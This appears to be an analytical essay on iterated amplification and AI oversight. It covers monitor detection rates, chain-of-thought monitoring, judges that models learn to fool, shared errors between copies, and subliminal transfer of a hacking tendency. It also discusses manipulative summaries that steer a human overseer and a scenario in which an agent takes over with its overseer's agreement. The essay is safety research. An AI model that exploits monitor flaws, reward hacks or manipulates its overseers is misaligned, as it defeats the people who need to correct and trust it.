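In Backdoor Code, the overseer inspects a program only if it contains a working backdoor, so an overseer that always raised the alarm would never lose. A higher win rate could therefore mean that more capable models understand code better, or only that they raise the alarm more often.

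*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) scores a monitor by multiplying the share of bad cases it flags by the share of acceptable cases it leaves alone. A monitor that flags everything therefore scores zero. One that catches 90% of misbehaviour but flags 30% of honest work scores 0.63, while one that catches 70% and flags 5% of honest work scores 0.67.

The same trade-off affects an overseer that spends more computation on each case. In Backdoor Code, every overseer gave five separate verdicts and the majority decided. Voting makes an overseer more consistent, so it lowers the detection rate when a single verdict is usually wrong. If a single verdict detects a certain kind of backdoor 70% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of five detects it 84% of the time. If the single-verdict rate is 40%, the majority's rate falls to 32%.

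The developers could instead raise the alarm if any of the five verdicts is unfavourable. This would increase detection from 40% to 92%. However, if each verdict has a 10% chance of wrongly accusing an honest agent, the false alarm rate would be 41%, compared with under 1% for a majority vote. An overseer that rejects so much honest work would give the agent poor incentives, as in the earlier example of penalties for plagiarism.

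These calculations treat the five verdicts as independent, but copies of one model are likely to make some of the same mistakes. More verdicts also don't give the overseer new information. Backdoor Code tested only voting. A team that divided up the inspection might find the fault when five copies reading the whole program would all miss it, for example by having one copy trace how the program handles the last two days of the rubbish schedule.

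Wang's experiments with arithmetic judges are closer to the comparison that matters for iterated amplification, because they paired the same agent with judges of different sizes. Larger judges within a model family were harder to fool, but they had only more parameters, while an amplified overseer would get its advantage from more time to think.

### Ability and access to the agent's reasoning

A monitor can also detect more misbehaviour when it has access to more information. In *CoT Monitoring*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used GPT-4o to look for reward hacking by o3-mini, a more capable OpenAI model, on programming tasks. The monitor was far more effective when it read o3-mini's reasoning than when it saw only its actions and outputs. An overseer that can read the agent's reasoning can therefore do well even when it is less capable than the agent.

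This supports Christiano's hope that seeing the agent's reasoning could reduce the capability gap the overseer needs. In the formula, this access increases a, the overseer's advantage at equal ability, and leaves L unchanged. If reading the reasoning were worth 200 points in a game, an overseer with no lead would win as often as one with a 200-point lead and a slope of 1 that saw only the agent's actions.

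The benefit of access to a model's reasoning varies a great deal between tasks. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) studies models that pass information through the same layers several times, which lets them do more computation without writing more words. Monitors that saw only the models' actions did much worse overall than monitors that read their reasoning. For the larger model, though, the action-only monitors scored between 77 and 99 out of 100 on three tasks and below 7 on two others, labelled health and safety.

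More unwritten computation sometimes made the actions less informative. When the smaller model went from four passes to eight, the action-only score on one task fell from 46 to 3. For the larger model, the score on the same task rose from 83 to 94. So an agent that thinks more before it acts doesn't always become harder to monitor. But an overseer that can't see the agent's reasoning can lose nearly all of its ability to detect a fault, even if the overseer is as capable as before.

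Researchers disagree about how much a monitor's ability matters once it can read the agent's reasoning. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* treats monitorability as a property of the agent that doesn't depend on any particular monitor's capabilities. It compares different agents using one main monitor, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and a second model as a check. By contrast, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) argues that even clear and faithful reasoning is useful only if the monitor is capable enough to recognise danger in it and doesn't collude with the agent or accept a biased justification. On this view, developers should treat the monitor's detection rate as the final test, because a model can do well on every measure of reasoning quality and still evade the monitor.

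The second view seems more plausible for an agent that does difficult work. A monitor can recognise a written plan to cheat on a test without understanding much about programming, and reward hacking of the kind that Baker and colleagues studied may often be that explicit. But a written design for a particle accelerator could include a step that only a very good physicist would recognise as dangerous. Reading the agent's reasoning can therefore help a less able overseer only to the extent that it understands what it reads.

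To separate the effect of a monitor's ability from that of its access to the agent's reasoning, researchers would have to test weak and strong monitors on the same cases, with and without that reasoning. Baker and colleagues varied access, while Engels and colleagues varied ability. *How does information access affect LLM monitors* reports a gain of 31.5 percentage points for a monitor that combines a weaker model with a stronger one, but that combination changed both the monitor's ability and how it handled information.

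### Checking a laboratory's strongest model

Laboratories already use models to check other models, partly because people can't keep up. OpenAI considers it impractical, and perhaps impossible, for a person to review more than 10,000 lines of complex code written by a more skilled programmer. Its experiment with GPT-4o and o3-mini tested whether a weaker model could help.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, from Google DeepMind, gives instructions that any capable language model can follow to rate another model's reasoning for legibility and coverage. The researchers first confirmed that the ratings fell when they damaged the reasoning, then rated several frontier models, which scored highly. They recommend using the method to track how changes in a model's design affect its ordinary reasoning, and running separate stress tests for models that try to evade a monitor.

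Neither approach requires the checker to be stronger than the model it checks, and a laboratory has no stronger model to check its most capable one. It can use a less capable model, as Anthropic did when Sonnet 5 repaired an early version of Opus 4.8, another copy of the same model, or an amplified version of it. With another copy, L is zero and the result depends on whether the task favours the overseer.

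The first two options can work well when the checker has a good test or can read reasoning that reveals the misbehaviour. But they don't show that a team of copies judges a copy's behaviour better than a single copy does, which Christiano's argument requires. A laboratory could measure this with a model it has already deployed, by planting faults in the model's work and comparing how many are found by one copy, a team of five and a team of 20, at the same rate of false alarms. If the team of 20 found no more faults than the team of five, the extra copies would use more computing power without improving safety.

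### Agents trained against their overseer

Engels and colleagues used games that measure how well models follow an instruction to deceive. They deliberately studied forms of oversight that involve no training, and suggested applying the ratings to training as future work. An agent in iterated amplification might never be told to deceive, but its training could still lead it to exploit its overseer's mistakes.

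In the arithmetic experiments, when Wang trained the smaller agent with a 7-billion-parameter judge, the share of the agent's wrong answers that the judge rejected fell from 84% to 53%. If each wrong answer counts as one game, the judge's lead fell from about 290 rating points to about 20.

Zhou's results imply losses of a similar size or larger. When the judge was a fixed copy of the original model, it lost about 255 points during training with a 4-billion-parameter model and about 490 with an 8-billion-parameter model. These figures are inferred from the published rates, and the judges gave quick verdicts on simple problems. Even so, developers who measured an overseer's lead before training and planned to rely on it throughout could lose most or all of it within a single round.

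A rating from before training is therefore at best a starting point. Developers would have to keep measuring detection while the agent learns, using cases where they know the right verdict and including enough of the agent's recent work to notice new ways of fooling the overseer. The experiments also stopped after one agent. In iterated amplification, copies of that agent would help to form the next overseer, and these studies did not test whether the copies would recognise the kind of mistake the agent had learned to get past its own overseer.

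## Whether an amplified overseer can itself be trusted

A capable overseer gives little protection if it has harmful aims. Christiano's induction rules out this case with the bootstrapping lemma, the claim that amplifying an aligned agent produces an aligned overseer. But the overseer is built from copies of the previous round's agent, which keep any faults left by that agent's training. Even copies without faults might together form a system that pursues a goal none of them has.

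### A group whose members don't see the whole

Yudkowsky's question in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* about how agents who live for one day could invent Hessian-free optimisation also concerns trust. He says the agents may never reach the idea, because nobody can learn enough in a day. Or they may reach it by following rules for passing messages, in which case the group as a whole understands the method but no member does. The members' good intentions then have no effect, because someone who doesn't understand the method can't tell whether the group is using it for good or ill.

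The argument reverses a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, in which a person who speaks only English answers questions in Chinese by following written instructions. Searle concluded that the whole system doesn't understand Chinese, because none of its parts does. Yudkowsky thinks the system can understand Chinese anyway, and that the person inside therefore can't influence what it does, such as which dishes it orders in a restaurant.

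In the transit example, one copy adds up construction costs, another compares journey times and another merges two lists. If the finished plan repeatedly directs money to one contractor, the pattern may not be visible in any single copy's work.

Christiano agreed that a group of aligned agents can carry out misaligned optimisation, but he attributed misaligned aims to specific optimisation pressures, which he hoped to keep out. One commenter replied that the pressure is obviously there, since employers struggle to get even other humans to serve their interests. Christiano answered that removing the pressure was his goal, not something he claimed to have done. He also rejected the comparison with employees, because they bring aims that evolution and their own thinking have given them.

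He worried that people in the group might deliberately use powerful optimisation to stay competitive and be unable to align it. He also worried that ideas might spread because they are good at spreading, whether or not they are true or useful, and that a member might sometimes begin to pursue a harmful goal, at random or in response to a particular situation.

How much the members understand depends partly on how long each one works. Another commenter thought that 100,000 scientists working for a week each, one after another, could plausibly replace one scientist working for a year, because a week is long enough to learn what the others have found and add to it. But the commenter doubted that ten million scientists working for ten minutes each could replace one scientist working for a week, unless they became "human transistors" running a program they didn't understand.

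Christiano replied that a group can divide up knowledge as well as work. If a theory has to satisfy two constraints, a different person can keep track of each. He saw more danger in problems that people solve through a flash of insight. A group could imitate insight by generating a huge number of possible solutions and testing them all, but this search might turn up a solution that fools the test. He hoped the group could also divide up the checking for such solutions, and that this checking would require only searches easier than the original.

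Giving each member less to read has advantages too, because a short message leaves little room to manipulate its reader. In 2018, Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach would fail, and *Prize for probable problems* records that Eric Langlois won $3,000 for arguing against relying on this protection. Langlois pointed out that systems with simple parts are often accidentally able to run any computer program. An attacker's input might therefore make the group run the attacker's program, even though no single member saw anything suspicious. He credited Saunders with the further point that members who see so little may also be worse at noticing such an attack.

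### The same aim with more power

An overseer can also become dangerous without its aims changing. In *ALBA*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong imagines a reward that perfectly matches human happiness in ordinary circumstances and in a few unusual ones that people have thought of. Each overseer passes this reward on to the next agent. Eventually, one agent becomes powerful enough to take over, and does so with its overseer's full agreement because they share the same objective. The agent then pushes the world into extraordinary circumstances, where the reward no longer matches happiness, and keeps maximising the reward.

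A stronger overseer doesn't help here, since the agent has nothing to hide from it. Armstrong asks when the agents became misaligned. It could have been in the last round, when the harm occurred, or in the first, when H trained an agent on a reward that was already wrong for situations nobody had encountered. He concludes that "aligned" has no clear meaning without reference to a level of capacity.

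Christiano's definition of alignment refers to an agent's capacity, which makes the bootstrapping lemma harder to prove. Armstrong's later critique, *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, helps explain why. Let Tₙ be the tasks agent Aₙ carries out and Pₙ the actions open to it. Armstrong accepts that developers can probably ensure Aₙ₊₁ is aligned on the old tasks, Tₙ, when it is limited to the old options, Pₙ. But they want to use it on the new tasks, Tₙ₊₁, with the new options, Pₙ₊₁. For example, a spam filter is aligned as long as it can't influence who sends or receives messages, but its record is little evidence of what it would do if it could.

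Keeping H in charge may not solve this. In later rounds, H relies on copies of the agent to summarise the facts and predict what each policy would do. Armstrong argues that the copies' choice of words could lead H to almost any decision, even if everything they say is true. A bias shared by all the copies could do this without any conspiracy between them.

Ordinary working habits could create such a bias without H or any of the copies choosing to train a manipulative agent. Armstrong imagines that H runs several copies on the same problem and stops as soon as one proposes a plan H likes. Suppose that 5% of the copies' plans are manipulative, and that H accepts 90% of these but only 30% of the honest ones. Manipulative plans then make up 14% of those H accepts. If each new agent learns to produce the mix that H accepted, and nothing else changes, the manipulative share grows to 32%, 59% and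 81% over the next three rounds.

A commenter replied that the article Armstrong based his critique on left out corrigibility, which is central to Christiano's plan. The agents only have to learn to be helpful and to keep the user in control, which may be easier than learning everything people value and may tolerate larger errors. A corrigible version of Armstrong's agent would presumably consult people before it changed the world beyond recognition. The same commenter warned that this advantage might be illusory, and that it depends on H trying to be corrigible.

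An agent also has to stay corrigible in situations that nobody can test. When a commenter on the prize announcement raised extreme situations, Christiano replied that his main concern was whether an agent stays corrigible in them. He thought corrigibility probably makes sense as a concept and is probably easy enough to learn, though he was far from certain. He was even less confident that the available techniques could prevent catastrophic failures in situations unlike those in training. Even a corrigible agent that asks for permission gives H real control only if it describes the options fairly, so Armstrong's point about summaries still applies.

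### How small failure rates grow

Christiano's list of possible dealbreakers for his approach includes errors that amplification makes larger. Suppose that an agent fails on 0.1% of questions and that the overseer needs 100 correct answers to reach a good verdict. If the failures are independent, the overseer fails with probability

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

If distillation copies this failure rate into the next agent, the next overseer relies on 100 answers, each with a 9.5% chance of being wrong. All 100 are right for only about one question in 22,000. Starting with a much better agent delays the problem by only a few rounds. If the first agent fails once in a billion questions, the first three overseers fail once in 10 million, once in 100,000 and once in 1,000, and the fourth fails 9.5% of the time.

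The calculation assumes that one bad answer is enough to ruin the verdict. H can often ignore an answer that is merely mistaken, such as an absurd cost estimate. But an answer that an agent designed to manipulate H might ruin the verdict by itself, so the assumption is more realistic for malign failures.

Christiano proposed to reduce the failure rate by having copies vote, which he calls *reliability amplification*. Three agents discuss a question and each proposes an answer. Each then votes for all the answers it approves of, and the system picks at random among those with the most approval. If an agent fails with probability ε and two good agents always outvote a bad one, the vote fails only when at least two agents fail, which has the probability

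3ε² − 2ε³

When ε is 0.1%, the vote fails about three times in a million. An overseer that needs 100 such answers then fails 0.03% of the time, so it is more reliable than the agents it consists of. The failure rate falls from round to round if it starts below about 0.33% and rises if it starts above that. If distillation adds more than about 0.08 percentage points per round, the rate rises wherever it starts.

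Good agents may not always outvote a bad one. Christiano's example is a question with 99 good answers and one bad one. If two good agents give different answers and neither recognises the other's as good, the vote can't single out the bad answer, and the failure rate stays at 1%. The agents also need similar abilities, because one very clever bad agent could persuade the other two. On a task with many steps, the agents have to agree on a plan, or the group will depend on whichever agent thought of the plan it follows.

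Voting also takes time that the agents could have spent on the question. Suppose amplification adds 300 rating points but makes failures 100 times as common. If each stage of voting lowers the rating by 50 points and makes failures ten times rarer, two stages restore the original failure rate and leave a gain of 200 points. If each stage lowers the rating by 150 points, no gain remains. Christiano thought it quite plausible, but not certain, that developers could improve ability and reliability together.

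Training by reward is less sensitive to random failures. If an overseer rates actions from 0 to 1 and gives a completely wrong rating at random 1% of the time, an action's average rating changes by at most 0.01, so an agent that learns from averages will still avoid very bad actions. This no longer holds if the overseer makes its mistakes on the same actions every time, because the average ratings of those actions will be wrong too.

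### When the voters make the same mistakes

Voting works only if the copies fail on different questions. In *universality and security amplification*, Christiano imagines a group of copies of himself who each have an irresistible urge to destroy the world on one day in a million. If the urge strikes at random, it is very unlikely to strike several copies at once, so a large group is much safer than one copy. But if some situation causes the urge, every copy in that situation may have it.

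Suppose that 10% of failures affect all three voters at once and the rest are independent. The table shows how often each overseer fails if it needs 100 answers, the first agent fails on 0.1% of questions, and distillation copies the overseer's failure rate exactly:

| | No voting | Voting, all failures independent | Voting, 10% of failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| First overseer | 9.5% | 0.03% | 1% |
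| Second overseer | Over 99.9% | 0.003% | 12% |
| Third overseer | Over 99.9% | 0.00002% | 99% |

If the voters share a small fraction of their failures, voting only delays the collapse by a round or two. Each verdict depends on 100 answers, so the failure rate falls only if the voters share fewer than 1% of their failures. Copies of one agent are the same neural network, so they are likely to share far more than that unless they see different information or reason differently.

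Different models share errors too. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar two models are by how often they choose the same option on multiple-choice questions, including the same wrong option. Accurate models agree often just because both are right, so the measure corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

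Chance agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if their errors were independent. For example, two models that each answer half of a set of ten-option questions correctly would agree on about 28% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 60%, κ is about 0.45.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. All nine judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation arises because accurate models resemble accurate judges. With accuracy held fixed, every judge still showed a correlation, between 0.35 and 0.65. In one case, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

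The researchers also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes were. If this trend continues, replacing copies of one agent with models from several companies will help less as the models improve. The study covers only multiple-choice questions with known answers, and its finding is a correlation, so it doesn't show what would happen if developers made a judge less similar to the agent.

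These results conflict with one of Christiano's suggestions for informed oversight: training the overseer's assistants together with the agent so that they share its internal workings. Sharing these may help the overseer find out what the agent knows, but it also makes the overseer more likely to miss whatever the agent misses. Developers might need some overseers that share the agent's knowledge and others trained separately.

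### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A fault in one agent may also reach the next through training data that looks harmless. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeat the experiment with models that anyone can download. They tell a "teacher" model that it loves a certain animal, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers and train a "student", which starts as the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining replies. Finally, they ask the student questions such as what its favourite animal is.

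In one set of runs, the share of the student's replies that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%, although the student was trained only on numbers. Nief and colleagues argue that this effect is fragile. It mostly disappeared when the standing instructions at the start of a conversation differed between training and testing. It also depended on LoRA, which leaves the original network unchanged and trains a small addition to it. The effect was strongest when the addition was medium-sized and disappeared when the researchers trained the whole network.

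Later results on these conditions conflict. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer without LoRA, even when the teacher and student differ in starting weights, size or architecture. It used base models, which have not been trained as chat assistants, so the two results may not be directly comparable. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), the effect is most consistent when both models derive from the same one, but can also occur between different models if the questions cover a broad range of subjects.

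In iterated amplification, the overseer and the agent it trains normally share an origin. Copies of Aₙ help produce the overseer's answers, and developers would often train Aₙ₊₁ starting from Aₙ or from the same base model. An overseer could therefore read every training example, find nothing wrong and still pass on a fault to Aₙ₊₁.

*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that worrying traits can pass from a teacher to its students. The teacher tended to win a game by hacking. Students trained only on numbers the teacher generated attempted to hack in 58.3% of episodes and won 43.2% of games. Skills transferred less completely. In a letter-counting test, the students' accuracy rose from 27.3% to at most 59.8%, and they always stayed below the teacher on such skills. An agent might therefore inherit its predecessor's tendencies even where it doesn't match its predecessor's abilities.

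*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) comes closest to the repeated rounds of iterated amplification, because each student becomes the teacher of the next. In chains where the trait reached the first student, it faded slowly over later generations. A trait may therefore eventually disappear if nothing reinforces it, but there would be no reason to expect it to fade if it also earned higher ratings.

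Filtering for suspicious content doesn't stop the transfer, but it may be possible to find where in the text it happens. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes earlier work that traced most of the effect to a few positions where teachers with different traits would have written different things. Leaving these positions out of training mostly removed the effect, but finding them requires knowing which trait to look for. The paper also questions what the students learn. A student whose teacher loves owls may pick up a preference for owls or only a tendency to mention them, and the usual tests can't distinguish the two. The hacking result is harder to explain as only a tendency to mention something, because those students acted on what they had learned.

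### When training finds the overseer's weak points

Training can also lead an agent to exploit faults in the overseer that no agent knows about. Wei Dai raised this in another online exchange, in reply to the claim that a smarter overseer with access to the agent's thoughts could detect an attack. He imagined an agent thinking about some unrelated topic in a way that happens to trigger a flaw in the overseer's evaluation. The agent thinks this way because training favoured whatever earned a high reward, not because it plans to deceive anyone. The lone bracket that fooled language-model judges is a small example, since an overseer looking for hostile intent would have found none.

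Hubinger agreed that the concern was real and suggested that the overseer study how each part of the agent arose. If an attack takes at least *r* training steps to develop, an amplified version of the model from before those steps can inspect every later version, find where the attack began and have the developers retrain from just before that point. Dai was puzzled that the overseer would have to inspect more versions for a slower attack, since a slower attack should be easier to deal with. Hubinger replied that the overseer could run a binary search over the versions.

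This approach still requires an overseer that isn't too easy to fool. Hubinger thought that might be achievable because an overseer that is merely unsure about an agent can ask for a more transparent one. He added that many attacks depend on the agent knowing something the overseer doesn't, and that successful informed oversight would prevent those. Dai objected that ruling out one class of attack proves little unless someone can list all the others. Hubinger hoped to avoid needing this list by having the overseer accept only agents it could verify were transparent.

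Hubinger also expected training to be much less intelligent than the agent, so the most dangerous attacks would come from the agent itself, which might manipulate its own training to make an attack look like an accident. Dai answered that a simple process with enough computing power would eventually find every flaw. Hubinger accepted this but expected the process to be slow and continuous, which would give the overseer time to notice. Dai wasn't convinced it would stay slow, because people can sometimes see where a series of small improvements is leading and jump straight to the end, and future training methods might do the same.

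Dai and Hubinger turned out to have been discussing different kinds of training. Hubinger had assumed that the agent would learn its answers by imitation and that the overseer's inspection would be a separate signal. Dai was much more optimistic about that setup, because training could exploit only the inspection. But he understood that Christiano and Ought, a research organisation studying how to divide up reasoning, planned to reward the agent for its answers as well. Training could then exploit any flaw in how the overseer judges answers, and there might be a great many. Hubinger was more sceptical of using reward than Christiano was, but he still thought that inspecting an agent's internals could reveal whether its highly rated answers were tricking the overseer.

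Dai's objection seems strongest in the early rounds, when the overseer is weak and Hubinger's answer relies on a person with good inspection tools. In later rounds, the overseer still has to recognise a flaw in its own judgement before the training history can help it. If its copies share the flaw, they may see only good answers.

### Using the previous generation as judge

Google DeepMind's safety plan includes a version of Christiano's induction. Developers can use an AI system they have already aligned as the judge when they align the next generation. In a 2025 online discussion of the plan, a critic doubted that any existing model is fully aligned, and expected each new model to be at most as well aligned as its judge, and probably less so.

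Rohin Shah thought either outcome was possible. A more powerful model is better at finding inputs on which another model would misbehave, so developers can train its successor on more varied situations. A flawed judge could then help produce a model with fewer flaws. Sonnet 5's repair of an early version of Opus 4.8 is some evidence for this, although a separate audit assessed the results.

The critic also invoked Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. Shah asked which measure the critic meant, since without a specific measure the objection amounted to saying that something could go wrong. The experiments with language-model judges suggest that it could be the judge's own rating.

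They disagreed partly because they saw existing models differently. The critic thought that training on human feedback already fails, because it makes bad outputs less likely without making a model care about what people intend. Shah thought this training currently works. If the critic is right, there is no trustworthy overseer to start with, and repeating the process can't produce one.

If the first judge is mostly trustworthy, both predictions can come true at different times. Suppose a model has 100 faults, of which its judges can recognise 80. Each round adds ten recognisable faults and two unrecognisable ones, and the judge then removes 90% of all the recognisable ones. The total falls from 100 to 31 and then to about 26, as Shah's argument would suggest. After that, it rises by nearly two per round because unrecognisable faults accumulate. To keep the total falling, each new judge would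 have to recognise faults that its predecessors missed, including those it inherited from them.
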